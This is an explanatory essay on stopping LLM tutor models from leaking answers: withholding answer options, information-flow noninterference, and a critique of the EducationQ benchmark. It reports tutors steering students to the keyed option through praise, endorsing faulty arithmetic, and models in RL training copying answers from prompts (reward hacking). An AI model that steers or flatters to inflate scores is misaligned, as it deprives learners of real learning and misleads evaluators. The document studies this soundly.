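# Keeping a Teacher Model from Leaking Answers by Withholding the Answer Options

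## What it means for a teacher model to leak an answer

A teacher model is a language model that helps somebody answer a question without answering it for them. Schools use these models with pupils. Researchers also pair them with a second language model that plays the pupil, either to measure how well the teacher teaches or to train the pupil model. Teacher models have difficulty withholding answers because developers train them mostly to answer questions. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) calls them "natively poor at teaching". Engineers therefore add safeguards. They can withhold the list of possible answers from the teacher, and they can instruct it not to reveal the answer.

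### One question and three replies

In a multiple-choice question, a shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent, then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. How does the final price compare with the original? The choices are (A) the same, (B) 4 per cent lower, (C) 4 per cent higher, and (D) it depends on the original price. A student picks A, thinking the two changes cancel. But a coat that starts at 100 goes up to 120, and 20 per cent of 120 is 24, so the final price is 96 and the right choice is B.

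The student is the person or model that receives help and has to answer. The teacher is the model that gives the help and must not give away the answer. The answer options are the four listed choices, without any sign of which is right. The key is the recorded correct answer, here B. A correctness mark is a message from the system telling the teacher whether the student's choice was right, such as "incorrect" when the student chose A.

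Suppose the teacher replies that the coat ends up 4 per cent cheaper, so the student should choose B. This is a direct leak, meaning a reply that states the answer or names the right option. It would still be a direct leak without the letter B, because "4 per cent cheaper" is the answer.

Now suppose the teacher writes, "Nearly! But the second 20 per cent comes off a bigger price. So did the shop take off more than it added?" The reply doesn't state the answer, but the student can hardly say anything but yes. That means the price fell, and only option B is lower than the original price, so the student reaches B without calculating anything. Steering means moving the student to the right option without stating it, and well-placed praise can do it as easily as a pointed question.

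A third reply might be, "Choose a starting price and work out the two changes one after the other." The student still has to work out what the second percentage applies to and do the arithmetic. A student who takes 20 off 120 will get back to 100 and still be wrong. The possibility of this mistake is a fair sign that the hint leaves the student some work to do.

Answer leakage, which includes both the direct leak and the steer, is help that lets the student reach the correct answer without doing the reasoning the task is meant to require. Judging whether a reply leaks therefore depends on knowing what the exercise is for. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, counts disclosing the answer, disclosing the decisive calculation, and narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer builds the key step, but only where nobody has authorised the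 disclosure. After a student has failed the coat problem three times, for example, the lesson may call for a full worked solution, even though the same solution would have been a leak earlier in the lesson.

Hints that narrow the search are hard to judge. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two algebra hints. "Try factoring the left-hand side" points to a strategy that the student might have found alone, while writing out x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3) performs the step. Many real replies fall between the two. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares how tutors treat students of different backgrounds, defines a leak differently for its human annotators and for the language model that graded the same replies. The annotators passed any reply that only hinted at a direction. The grading model was told to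 choose "leak" when in doubt, and to count hints so specific "that only one next thought is possible". The advice to choose a starting price passes easily under the annotators' definition but is doubtful under the grader's. The grader and the humans still reached an agreement score of 0.87 out of 1 on 180 tutor turns. Under either definition, help phrased as a question can still leak, and a turn can earn credit for setting the student a concrete sub-task and also count as a leak.

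### Where the harm falls

Leakage inflates the score in a test of teaching. The usual score is the learning gain, which is the student's accuracy after the help minus its accuracy before. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) tests how well language models teach. Its student model got 46.97 per cent of a set of hard science questions right before any help and 59.60 per cent after conversations with the strongest teacher, a gain of 12.63 points. The student answered the same questions both times, and could see the conversation the second time. If a teacher had simply given the correct answers and the student had copied them, the gain would have been 53 points without any teaching.

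Macina and colleagues point out that the easiest way for a tutor to raise the gain on retests of this kind is to state the solution, because that places it in the student's context. They instead tested the student on a fresh variant of the problem and blanked out everything the tutor had said, so that only the student's own notes could help. Stating the solution was no longer an advantage, but the score still could not show which tutors were doing it. They trained one small tutor with and without a rule that voided its reward whenever it gave away the solution or stated something false. The tutor gave away the solution in 31 per cent of conversations with the rule and 61 per cent without it, but the student's gain, as a share of the possible improvement, was similar, at 0.25 with the rule and 0.23 without it. The comparison rests on a single training run for each version, but it suggests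 that a good learning gain should not be taken as evidence that the teacher withheld the solution.

When the student is itself a model in training, leakage teaches it to copy answers instead of solving problems. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt problems many times and strengthens whatever led to correct answers, which includes copying if the help contains the answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters reached nearly full reward within a few training steps when the prompt stated the correct answer. Writing the answer as 3×3+3 instead of 12 slowed the model down, and longer chains of arithmetic slowed it further, but it ended up close to full reward with every version. A steer is also a disguised clue, so a student in training can presumably learn to exploit it in the same way.

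*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) offers a working definition of the resulting habit, in which the model is right with the hint and wrong once it is removed. Taken literally, this also covers an honest hint that a struggling student needed, so it is more useful to ask how the student does later without help. Xia and colleagues have some evidence on this from training a hint-writing model alongside the model that solved the problems. In one version the hint-writer was rewarded for getting the solver unstuck; in the other it also lost reward when the solver's correct solutions would have been unlikely without the hint. On one geometry problem, the unpenalised hint-writer set up the coordinates and equations, and the solver succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts. The penalised one suggested only introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and the solver succeeded in 13 per cent. Yet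 the solvers trained under the penalty did slightly better on mathematics tests without hints, averaging 24.6 per cent against 23.7 for a smaller model and 44.2 against 42.7 for a larger one.

When a tutor leaks answers to human students, they lose the practice of working them out. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. A plain chat version raised practice grades by 48 per cent, but once the researchers took it away, those students scored 17 per cent below students who had never had it. Another version, GPT Tutor, had instructions to give hints in small steps. It raised practice grades by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later loss, but its students did not end up ahead of the control group.

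The loss can appear quickly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which adults worked through fraction problems for about fifteen minutes, some with an AI assistant that already had each solution. On three final problems without help, the assisted group solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent. Participants who said they used the assistant mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked it for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this last comparison could reflect who asks for answers, although the groups had performed about equally on a pretest.

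AI help can still improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some of their 211 undergraduates use any AI tool while studying a new topic. Those students scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards (by 0.28 standard deviations) and a week later (by 0.21). Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The few who had it do the writing handed in much better essays that day but had no advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards working with the AI instead of having it do the work. Later test scores rose in four of them. In the other two, a scaffolded tutor did no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chat but did not raise their exam scores. This evidence for guarding the answer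 is good but not uniform. The aim is for learners to do the reasoning themselves, which a safeguard can influence only indirectly.

### Withholding and instructing

Before each reply from a teacher model, a program assembles the model's input, called its context: the instructions, the question, the conversation so far, and perhaps the student's latest answer and a mark showing whether it was correct. The model cannot see the database that stores the answer key or the student's screen. It can draw only on its context, what it learned in training, and the results of any tools the system gives it, such as a web search or a file reader.

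Withholding means building the system so that a piece of information never enters the teacher's input. If the program leaves out the answer options, and neither the student's messages nor a tool supplies them, the teacher cannot copy them from its input, however the student asks. It could still guess them, or recall them if its training data contained the question. Withholding guarantees only that the teacher cannot copy the options, but this holds whether or not the teacher follows its instructions.

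An instruction not to reveal the answer leaves the information available to the teacher model and relies on the model to follow the instruction. Gold and Geng, at Boston University, tested this approach in a homework assistant for 127 students in a data science course. They gave the model the assignments and solutions, and told it to reply with leading questions and not give answers directly. They logged every conversation and coded the replies for, among other things, the degree of answer leak. With this kind of safeguard, such coding is the only way to find out what the students received. GPT Tutor also relied on an instruction and had the solution to each problem in its prompt. Its results support using an instruction, but the plain version lacked both the instruction and the solutions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

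A teacher model also tends to reveal information it can see when it helps a student. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a teacher model with a private outline of the reasoning continued the student's own text, and some of its continuations referred openly to the outline, which the student could not see. The paper concludes that the guidance introduced shortcuts more than it corrected errors. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, the hint-writer also saw the reference solution, and a rule disqualified any hint that leaked the final answer. Yet one hint they present as conceptual, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, gives the result as "just above 25", when the diagonal is exactly 25.

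A designer can combine withholding with instruction and add a release gate, a check that every reply must pass before the student sees it. The choice of what to withhold matters as much as the method, because the answer options and the key are separate pieces of information. A teacher that receives only the text of the coat question, without the options or the key, can still calculate that the price ends up 4 per cent lower and tell the student. It cannot tell which letter is correct, but the student has the options and can match the number to "B".

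The tutors that Macina and colleagues compared were in a similar position. They were given the problem and the conversation but not the reference solution, so they had to work out the mathematics themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave away the solution in 93 per cent of conversations. Qwen3-14B, another open model, did so in 98 per cent, though this figure is less reliable because many of its conversations ended early. Two Gemini models did so in 5 and 7 per cent, and one of them was also the judge. Since none of the tutors had the reference solution, its absence cannot explain why some gave away the solution much more often than others.

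## How a barrier that withholds the options is built

EducationQ is the clearest published case of withholding the answer options from a teacher model. Shi and colleagues give the teacher the question, the student's attempt and a mark showing whether it was correct, and instruct the teacher not to reveal the correct answer. Their paper prints most of the prompts, so a reader can trace what information reaches the teacher and how.

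### One question from start to finish

The 1,498 questions come from two existing benchmarks. Of these, 198 are science questions from GPQA Diamond, which non-experts get right less than a third of the time. The other 1,300 are from MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. These 1,300 cover 13 subjects at ten levels of difficulty, with ten questions for each combination.

Each question goes through a pre-test, a dialogue and a post-test. In the pre-test, the student, an open model called Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives the question with all its options, reasons step by step and answers with a letter. The program checks the letter against the answer key and stores the result. For the coat question, it would store the student's explanation that a 20 per cent rise and a 20 per cent cut cancel out, the letter A, and the mark "Incorrect".

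The dialogue lasts five rounds. In each one the teacher asks a new question, adding a correction or feedback if needed, and the student replies. The recommended maximum in the prompts is 150 tokens per turn (a token is a word or a piece of one). Teachers used about 74 on average and the student about 260, so most of the text comes from the student, which can see the options. Questions that the student had already answered correctly get a dialogue too, so a teacher can also talk the student out of a right answer.

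In the post-test the student answers the same question again, with its original reasoning and the whole dialogue in its context.

### Who receives what

Shi and colleagues state three rules for what the teacher and student can see. The teacher cannot see any of the answer options. The student cannot see the correctness mark during the dialogue and can learn about its mistakes only from the teacher. The student keeps the complete question, including the options. The prompt templates in the appendix give the remaining details.

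| Item | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Question text | Yes | Yes |
| Answer options | No | Yes |
| Key | No | No |
| Student's reasoning in the pre-test | Yes | Yes |
| Student's chosen letter | Yes | Yes |
| Correctness mark | Yes | No, unless the teacher mentions it |
| Dialogue so far | Yes | Yes |

None of the three rules mentions the key or the chosen letter. The teacher lacks the key because its input template has no place for it, but the template does include the letter. A bare "A" is not much use to a teacher without the options, although the student's reasoning will often make clear what A stood for.

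The student's setup is less clear. Its template has a slot for pre-test information, which a setting called include_pretest_info switches on or off. The setting was presumably on, because otherwise the student would enter the dialogue without the question or the options. But the student's version of this information needs the options and must not contain the mark, while the teacher's version contains the mark and no options. The appendix prints only the teacher's version. A programmer who rebuilt the system from the paper and used one format for both would break two of the three rules.

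The instruction is in the teacher's system message, the text that precedes the conversation. The message describes the teacher as an expert in the subject and tells it to ask thought-provoking questions "without revealing the correct answers or specific details of the pre-test questions". Since the teacher has no answer key, the ban on correct answers can only apply to answers it has worked out, guessed or picked up from the student, and the instruction is the only safeguard for those. The ban on details of the questions protects very little, because the student can already see the question, and teachers in the published dialogues discuss those details freely. The message also tells the teacher to prepare the student for the post-test, and giving away the answer would be an effective way to do that.

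### Copying only what the teacher may have

The program that writes the teacher's prompt has access to everything. In EducationQ's standard format, each stored question has seven fields: an identifier, the question text, the options, the correct answer, the position of the correct answer in the list, a worked explanation, and the subject. The barrier therefore depends on which of these the program copies. Shi and colleagues describe it as a strict control on the flow of data and print the resulting template. A minimal version of the code behind such a template could look like this:

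```
QUESTION_FIELDS = [subject, question_id, question_text]
ATTEMPT_FIELDS  = [reasoning, chosen_letter, mark]

build_teacher_input(stored_question, attempt, dialogue):
    input = teacher_instructions
    for each field in QUESTION_FIELDS:
        add stored_question[field] to input
    for each field in ATTEMPT_FIELDS:
        add attempt[field] to input
    add dialogue to input
    return input
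```

The options stay out because no line of the program copies them. A programmer could instead copy the whole stored question and delete the forbidden fields, but that is much riskier. It is easy to delete the options and the correct answer but forget the answer's position and the worked explanation. Even if the list of deletions is complete at first, a colleague may later add a field for common wrong answers or hints for human markers, and the program will pass it to the teacher until someone forbids it. With a list of permitted fields, a new field stays out until someone adds it to the list.

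Mistakes are also easier to notice with a permitted list than with a list of deletions. If the permitted list is too short, the teacher lacks something it needs and its replies get visibly worse. A list of deletions that is too short lets through material the teacher shouldn't see, which may well improve its replies.

A permitted list checks the names of fields and not their contents, so it doesn't help if somebody has pasted the choices into the question text. It can also fail when two fields share a name. In EducationQ's stored questions, the field called "answer" contains the correct answer, but in the teacher's template the placeholder with the same name stands for the student's choice. A program that merged the two records could give the teacher the correct answer under a permitted name, which is why the sketch above uses "chosen_letter". The teacher and the student must also have separate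 contexts, because the student's context contains the options and the teacher would see them if they shared one.

*ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutor at Old Dominion University that uses this method in a real course. Several models divide the work of helping students with quantum computing exercises, and each has its own list of inputs. The model that handles lecture videos, for example, receives the student's query, the title of the current exercise and a transcript, while the instructions for grading an exercise go to a separate marking model. To prevent complete solutions, however, the designers relied on instructions that forbid the model that diagnoses code and the model that writes the final reply from producing them.

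The same system withholds students' names from a model that answers the instructor's questions about the class. The program replaces the names with pseudonyms before the model receives any data, so the model cannot look them up. But Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides point out that what a student asked, or admitted not understanding, can be enough to identify them. A tutoring system that removes the options but passes on the student's own words has the same problem, because those words can reveal the options. Their pilot, with five students and 334 chat turns, is evidence that the arrangement can run for a semester, but it did not test whether anything leaked.

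### Noninterference

Ideally, the barrier would have the property known in computer security as noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They had in mind systems shared by people with different security clearances, and SRI, where they worked, credits the idea with providing the formal basis for military security policies on such systems.

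Their definition treats the system as a machine that moves from state to state as users give it commands. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out the sequence. Let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence after deleting every command that came from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if

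out(*w*, *u*) = out(*P*(*w*), *u*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*. In other words, the members of *G′* would see exactly the same thing if *G* had never touched the machine. The condition has to hold for every possible sequence, so a system that leaks only in rare circumstances fails it.

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, spells out an assumption behind this: the machine contains nothing sensitive at the start, and secrets enter only through commands. In a teaching system the secret is already in the stored question, so it is easier to imagine changing it than deleting a command. Write *T*(*v*, *h*) for the teacher's complete input, where *h* is the hidden item and *v* is everything else that was fixed before the student began. The hidden item does not interfere with the teacher if

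*T*(*v*, *h*) = *T*(*v*, *h′*)

for every *v* and every pair of values *h* and *h′*. If the equation holds for the options, then replacing them with a completely different list leaves the teacher's input the same to the last character.

EducationQ does not meet this condition, although the options field is absent from the teacher's input. The reason is where the other fields come from:

```
reasoning, chosen_letter = student(question_text, options)
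mark = "Correct" if chosen_letter equals key, otherwise "Incorrect"
teacher_input = instructions + question_text + reasoning
                + chosen_letter + mark + dialogue
```

In the coat question, the student thinks that the two changes cancel, finds "the same" under A and stops. If the list had offered "8 per cent lower" in place of "the same", the student would find its answer missing, and might start again and write something quite different. The teacher would then receive different reasoning, even though the question text had not changed. The student's five replies during the dialogue depend on the options in the same way, because it can see the list when it writes each one.

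The teacher's input also depends on the answer key, but only through the one-word mark. If the stored key were A instead of B, the student's reasoning and letter would stay the same, but the mark would change from "Incorrect" to "Correct".

The copying step on its own satisfies noninterference. If the student's attempt and the dialogue are held fixed, changing the options cannot change what the program in the sketch produces. In this sense, Shi and colleagues are right that their controls technically prevent the teacher from accessing the options, but the teacher may still have information about them.

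Goguen and Meseguer also defined a weaker policy, channel control, that describes EducationQ better. It lets two groups affect each other, but only through a stated set of commands. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studied cases like this, where the options may influence the student and the student may influence the teacher, but the options may not influence the teacher directly. For EducationQ, the policy would be that the options can reach the teacher only through what the student writes and does, and the key only through the mark, so a designer would know to inspect those channels.

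Even full noninterference would not stop people from inferring forbidden information from information they are allowed to have, a limit Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged at the outset. A teacher makes this kind of inference when it works out the coat's final price for itself.

### What the study found

Shi and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 as teachers. The student began at 47.73 per cent on the full set of questions, and every teacher raised its score. The gains ranged from 1.20 points with Phi-3.5-mini to 11.01 with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The second-largest gain was 7.48, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the Llama model as teacher, the student corrected 200 answers, roughly a quarter of the about 780 it had missed, and changed 36 from right to wrong.

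The measurement looks fairly stable. When Shi and colleagues ran three of the teachers twice on 448 questions, no gain changed by more than about 0.2 points. They also replaced the student with two other models, and the three teachers in that comparison ranked in the same order each time.

The ranking gives some indirect evidence about leakage. If teachers had mostly been solving the questions and passing on the answers, the more capable ones should have produced the largest gains. But Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from the same family as the top-ranked teacher, produced a gain of only 6.14 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced only 3.81. The top-ranked teacher was the same model as the student, so it had no extra knowledge of chemistry or law to pass on, although it did have the correctness mark, which the student lacked. This is evidence against wholesale disclosure of answers, but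 it is compatible with occasional leaks and with any amount of steering. Models that can solve more of these questions can also leak more answers, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to how newer teachers would behave behind the same barrier.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from teaching, because the study has no condition in which the student thinks about the question for five more rounds without a teacher. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in a similar set-up. On olympiad mathematics, students with up to ten attempts and no feedback improved by 20.7 points on average, compared with 36.9 points with the best available teacher. Those students stopped as soon as a checking program accepted an answer, so an extra attempt could never lower their score, whereas in EducationQ it can. Repetition may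 therefore account for a smaller share of the gain in EducationQ, but there is no reason to assume that share is zero.

### The human check

The direct evidence that teachers did not give answers away comes from eight reviewers (seven qualified educators and one of the paper's authors). They read 50 pairs of dialogues without knowing which models had produced them, and none reported a teacher directly revealing an answer. Shi and colleagues take this as validating their content rules. Each pair showed two teachers working on the same question, only one of whom had brought the student to the right answer. The reviewers gave the successful teachers 7.38 out of 10 on average and the others 6.41.

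The result is useful, but it supports a weaker claim, because the pairs came from a pool of 148 cases in which exactly one teacher had produced an improvement. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct turned 200 wrong answers into right ones, and only 37 of those were unique to it, so more than four fifths of its successes could not enter the sample. The excluded questions are probably the most prone to leaks. If one teacher can solve a question and leak the answer, others can probably solve it too, and the pool leaves out questions that several teachers improve.

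The sample is also small. If 7 of the 148 successful dialogues in the pool had contained a direct reveal, a random draw of 50 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. That estimate holds only if the reviewers would have noticed every reveal, which the questionnaire made difficult. It included the question, the options and the student's wrong answer, but its template has no place for the correct answer. On these specialist questions, a reviewer who didn't know the right answer could recognise "the answer is C" but might miss a correct value in a hint. Under the instructions, reviewers were to concentrate on the teachers' turns and could skim the student's.

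The wording of the question narrowed the review further. The reviewers were asked only whether a teacher had directly revealed the correct answer "when the student had not selected one". This excludes teachers who steered the student toward the answer, and those who confirmed an option once the student had proposed it, as happens in one of the published dialogues. The review is reasonable evidence that teachers seldom announced the answer outright in the kind of dialogue that the reviewers saw, but there is no figure for how often teachers led the student to it.

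The paper also doesn't measure the effect of each safeguard separately. Shi and colleagues varied the student model, the length of the turns and the number of rounds, but they report no run in which the teacher could see the options, and none in which they removed the instruction not to reveal answers. Separating the two effects would require running the same teachers on the same questions under all four combinations (options shown or withheld, instruction present or absent) and counting the leaks in each.

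### Withholding the question as well

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *TeachBench* that EducationQ's design risks leakage because the teacher teaches the very question on the test. Their own test withholds both the question and its options. A model labels each question from the Chinese university entrance examination with the syllabus points it draws on, and the teacher receives only those points, sometimes with example problems. For the coat question, the teacher might receive "percentage change". The teacher explains the topic over up to 30 turns, and then the student attempts the real question.

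This closes the routes for leaks that EducationQ leaves open. The dialogue starts from scratch, so the teacher gets no reasoning, letter or mark from the pre-test. The teacher's input still depends on the test question, which determines the labels, but a few syllabus headings reveal far less than a student's full working. The example problems are a greater risk. Gemini 2.5 Pro found them on the web or wrote them, and was told to produce new or "isomorphic" variants rather than copy past exam questions. An isomorphic variant is the same problem with different surface details. A second pass checked the examples for relevance, correctness and difficulty, but Li and colleagues list no check for overlap with the test. Their main results avoid this problem because the teachers in that experiment had only the syllabus points.

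In mathematics, the best teacher produced a gain of 7.63 points, while giving the student the list of syllabus points with no teaching produced 4.37. This suggests that more than half of the teacher's apparent benefit could come from the list alone. EducationQ does not include a comparison of this kind.

With the stricter barrier, the teacher cannot help with the student's actual mistake. It can explain percentages in general, but it cannot point out that this student took the second 20 per cent off the wrong amount. That may be acceptable for comparing how well models explain a topic, but a homework tutor needs to see the particular problem the pupil is stuck on.

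Cupiał and colleagues instead withhold both the answer and the solution by default, because they found that smaller models tended to leak solutions they were given. Their teacher sees the problem and the student's failed attempt. They also tested versions in which the teacher received the final answer or a full solution. Whether this extra information helped students depended on the task and the models. Withholding it may therefore reduce teaching quality less than expected, at least on some tasks. However, their comparison did not include withholding a list of answer options.

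## How the options return through the student's messages

EducationQ's teacher never receives the list of answer options, but it reads everything written by the student, who can see the list. Shi and colleagues print three dialogues in which the teacher succeeded, and in each one the student names the keyed option by its letter within the first two rounds. These dialogues show how the options get back to the teacher and what a teacher can then do with them, but not how often this happens, because they were chosen as illustrations.

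### The commission question

In question 240, a man called Daniel earns 6.5 per cent commission on his sales and has received $275.08. What were his sales? There are ten options, and only two are close to the right amount: E, $4,243, and F, $4,230. The key is E. But the division comes out exactly:

275.08 ÷ 0.065 = 4,232

The correct amount isn't on the list. F is off by $2 and E by $11. Sales of $4,243 would earn a commission of $275.80, so somebody probably swapped the last two digits of the commission when writing the question down.

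In the pre-test, the student set up the right division, got $4,230 and chose F, which the program marked as incorrect. No correct reasoning from the numbers in the question leads from there to E, so if the student switches to E, something other than arithmetic caused the change.

The teacher was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the model with the largest gains in the study. It first asked why the student had divided, and the student explained correctly. In round 2 the teacher pointed out that the answer of $4,230 "was marked as incorrect". The system hides this mark from the student, who learned of it only from the teacher. The student recalculated, got roughly $4,230 again, and told the teacher that option F on its list was $4,230 but that option E, $4,243, was also close. The student still preferred F, but the teacher now had both amounts and both letters.

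In round 3 the teacher asked whether the 6.5 per cent might be an approximation. The student divided 275.08 by 4,230 and got 0.0651 (the correct result is 0.06503, which rounds to 6.50 per cent). It decided that the true rate might be slightly above 6.5 per cent and that this favoured E. The teacher called this "a great point", but the reasoning is backwards, because at a higher rate Daniel needs lower sales to earn the same commission. At 6.51 per cent his sales would be about $4,225.50, which is further from E than at 6.5 per cent.

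The teacher then asked about sales that were not a whole number of dollars, such as $4,242.50. It probably didn't get that figure by working on the problem, since the division gives 4,232. The figure is 50 cents below option E, which the student had quoted in its last two replies. The teacher might have memorized the question during training, but the student's messages are the simpler explanation.

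The student multiplied $4,242.50 by 0.065 and reported $275.08, exactly the commission given in the question. The correct product is $275.76. The teacher did not correct the mistake and told the student in round 5 that it had made "a strong case for option E ($4,243) being the correct answer". In the post-test the student repeated its original division, got $4,230 again, and chose E because it was close to that figure.

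EducationQ records this as a gain of +1.0. The student has moved towards the answer key but away from the better calculation, and has also learned a false idea about commission rates.

Shi and colleagues present the dialogue as an example of sophisticated teaching. They praise the round 3 question about approximation in particular, and report that education experts who reviewed the case studies attributed the gains to teaching strategies rather than disclosure. By contrast, they criticise the larger Llama 3.1 405B, which asked the student to calculate, for repetitive practice. But this student needed to calculate, because a careful division would have given $4,232 and shown that none of the options was right. On the study's hundred mathematics questions, the larger model's gain was 8 points and the smaller one's was 2.

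Other benchmarks also contain faulty keys like this one. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) classes a key as an error when "another option is more correct", which describes question 240. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that benchmark makers copy such errors from older datasets into new ones. In a sample of 373 questions from MMLU, the benchmark that MMLU-Pro extends, expert reviewers had labelled only 9 as flawed. The share in EducationQ is probably higher, because its makers deliberately drew as many questions from the hardest level as from the easiest. They measured difficulty by how often leading models failed, and a wrong key makes good models fail. Land finds bad keys by looking for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the questions this method flagged, 81 per cent were mislabelled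 or subjective, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

### The jury question

Question 1057 better tests whether a teacher is teaching or steering. In it, a patent holder is suing a licensee in a US federal court and wants a jury, and the student must choose what the lawyer should do to secure the right to one. The eight options differ mainly in when the lawyer makes the demand. The answer marked correct is G, to include the demand in the complaint, the document that starts the lawsuit. The student chose H, a separate demand within 14 days after the complaint was served.

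Here, information about the options began reaching the teacher before the dialogue started, because the teacher received the student's pre-test reasoning. In it, the student rejected A because its 60-day period did not apply and dismissed B, C, E, F and G together as the wrong times. This revealed roughly A's content, but little more than the letters of the others.

Two teachers worked with the student on this question. Gemini 1.5 Pro began by asking how counterclaims might affect the timing of the demand. This made things worse, because the student switched to A, citing a rule that allowed 60 days after the close of the pleadings (the formal statements of each side's case). Gemini then asked whether waiting that long was wise and what advantages an earlier jury demand might have. The student replied that the lawyer could do so "in the complaint itself (Option G)". Gemini's next message opened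 with "You're thinking strategically now, excellent!" and its remaining questions started from a demand in the complaint. The student chose G in the post-test.

The other teacher, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, asked about the pros and cons of juries, a counterclaim, an appeal, an inconsistent verdict and a settlement, but not about the deadline. The student answered every question at length and then chose H again. Gemini's focus on timing, rather than general conversation about jury trials, evidently changed the student's answer. But a good teacher and one steering the student would both have focused on timing, so the comparison doesn't show which kind Gemini was.

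There is a good case for calling Gemini's work teaching. It questioned the student's claim about 60 days, and the student had to think of the complaint for itself. Several other options were also earlier than A, and a teacher steering towards G from the start would be unlikely to send the student to A first. *PIVOT* (2026), which sorts tutors' replies into types, distinguishes "focusing", where the tutor sends the student back to its own step and adds nothing, from "funneling", where the tutor adds a clue that narrows the choice but leaves real work to do. Gemini's second question was a bit of both, since the 60 days came from the student and the suggestion that earlier might be better came from Gemini.

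The case for steering is that Gemini's praise was a poor guide to whether the student had the law right, yet Gemini responded differently to the two options. Under Rule 38(b), as reproduced in Justia's *Rule 38. Right to a Jury Trial; Demand*, a party must serve a written demand no later than 14 days after the last pleading on the issue, and may include it in a pleading. The rule contains no 60-day period, but Gemini never told the student so and treated the invented deadline as a question of strategy. It later told the student that it was "absolutely right" that the patent holder would need a separate demand for a counterclaim. According to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure site's *Rule 38*, however, a demand that names no particular issues covers every issue a jury can try. When the student proposed A, Gemini replied only that it was "starting to consider the complexities", but when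 the student proposed G, the reply was "excellent".

The rule also raises a doubt about the answer key. H looks timely too, since the 14 days run from the defendant's answer, which comes after the complaint. MMLU-Pro added wrong options generated by GPT-4-Turbo to existing questions, and H may be one that turned out to be right. If so, the deadline can't explain why G is better than H, and the student could choose G over H only by accepting the teacher's hint that earlier is better.

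Teachers have long faced this difficulty. Brousseau (1984), in *Le rôle central du contrat didactique*, named it the Topaze effect, after the schoolmaster in a play by Marcel Pagnol. Topaze dictates "des moutons" (sheep), then pronounces the silent plural ending, "moutonsses", so that the boy will write the s. The boy can then write it without knowing how to spell the plural. *Constitution of the Classroom Environment* describes the general pattern, in which the hints become more and more transparent and the knowledge the pupil needs to answer changes. By round 4 of the commission question, the student needed only to notice that 4,242.50 is next to 4,243. The jury question is less clear-cut. At first the student needed to know a deadline, and after the second question it needed to know only which option came earliest, which is easier but still requires some knowledge.

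On balance, Gemini's second question was fair help, and Gemini started steering the student after that. In round 4 it asked whether including the demand in the complaint was "sufficient to secure a jury trial", which repeats the test question with option G filled in. The student could hardly say no, but it still gave a sound reason, that a complaint is a pleading and the rule allows a demand in a pleading. The student had already found G by then, so the steering only confirmed its choice.

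A new question would show what the student had learned. Suppose the complaint contained no demand and the defendant served its answer ten days ago. A student who knows the rule will say that four days are left, but one who has only learned that earlier is better will not. Macina and colleagues use variants of this kind in their post-test. They also hide the teacher's messages, but that would not be enough on the original question, because the student's own note that G is the answer would still be there.

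### Why these dialogues pass as clean

These dialogues are consistent with the reviewers' report of no direct disclosure, because the questionnaire covered only reveals made before the student had selected an answer. In the commission question, the student had already settled on E when the teacher named it. Zhao and colleagues use a similar definition, under which a tutor does not leak if it "confirms or rephrases content the student has already produced". They do count a near-equivalent form of the answer as a leak, so $4,242.50 would have counted if the student had not already written $4,243.

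These definitions make sense for a student who has worked something out, but they work badly when the student has a list of answer options, because it can read one out and wait for the teacher's reaction. In question 961, about a wife who plans to kill her husband and changes her mind, the student first chose F. In its first reply it switched to A and repeated that option's wording almost exactly. The teacher's next message began with "Good" and praised a specific, correct legal point. This is therefore a mild case, but the student also learned that A was a promising choice.

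The returned options also help the teacher to solve the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models with and without options. Those with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Some models can use the options even without the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), GPT-5.6 picked the right answer to 52 per cent of 400 legal questions from the options alone, when guessing would give about 23 per cent. DeepSeek R1 did no better than guessing. A student usually returns only two or three options, so a teacher will gain less than these models did. But the student tends to quote the options it finds plausible, and those are the most useful to the teacher.

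### Cleaning the student's messages

A designer can put a program between the student and the teacher to remove references to the options. The program has to clean the pre-test reasoning as well as the replies. Option letters are easy to remove because the teacher doesn't need to see "Option E" or the sentence that dismissed B, C, E, F and G.

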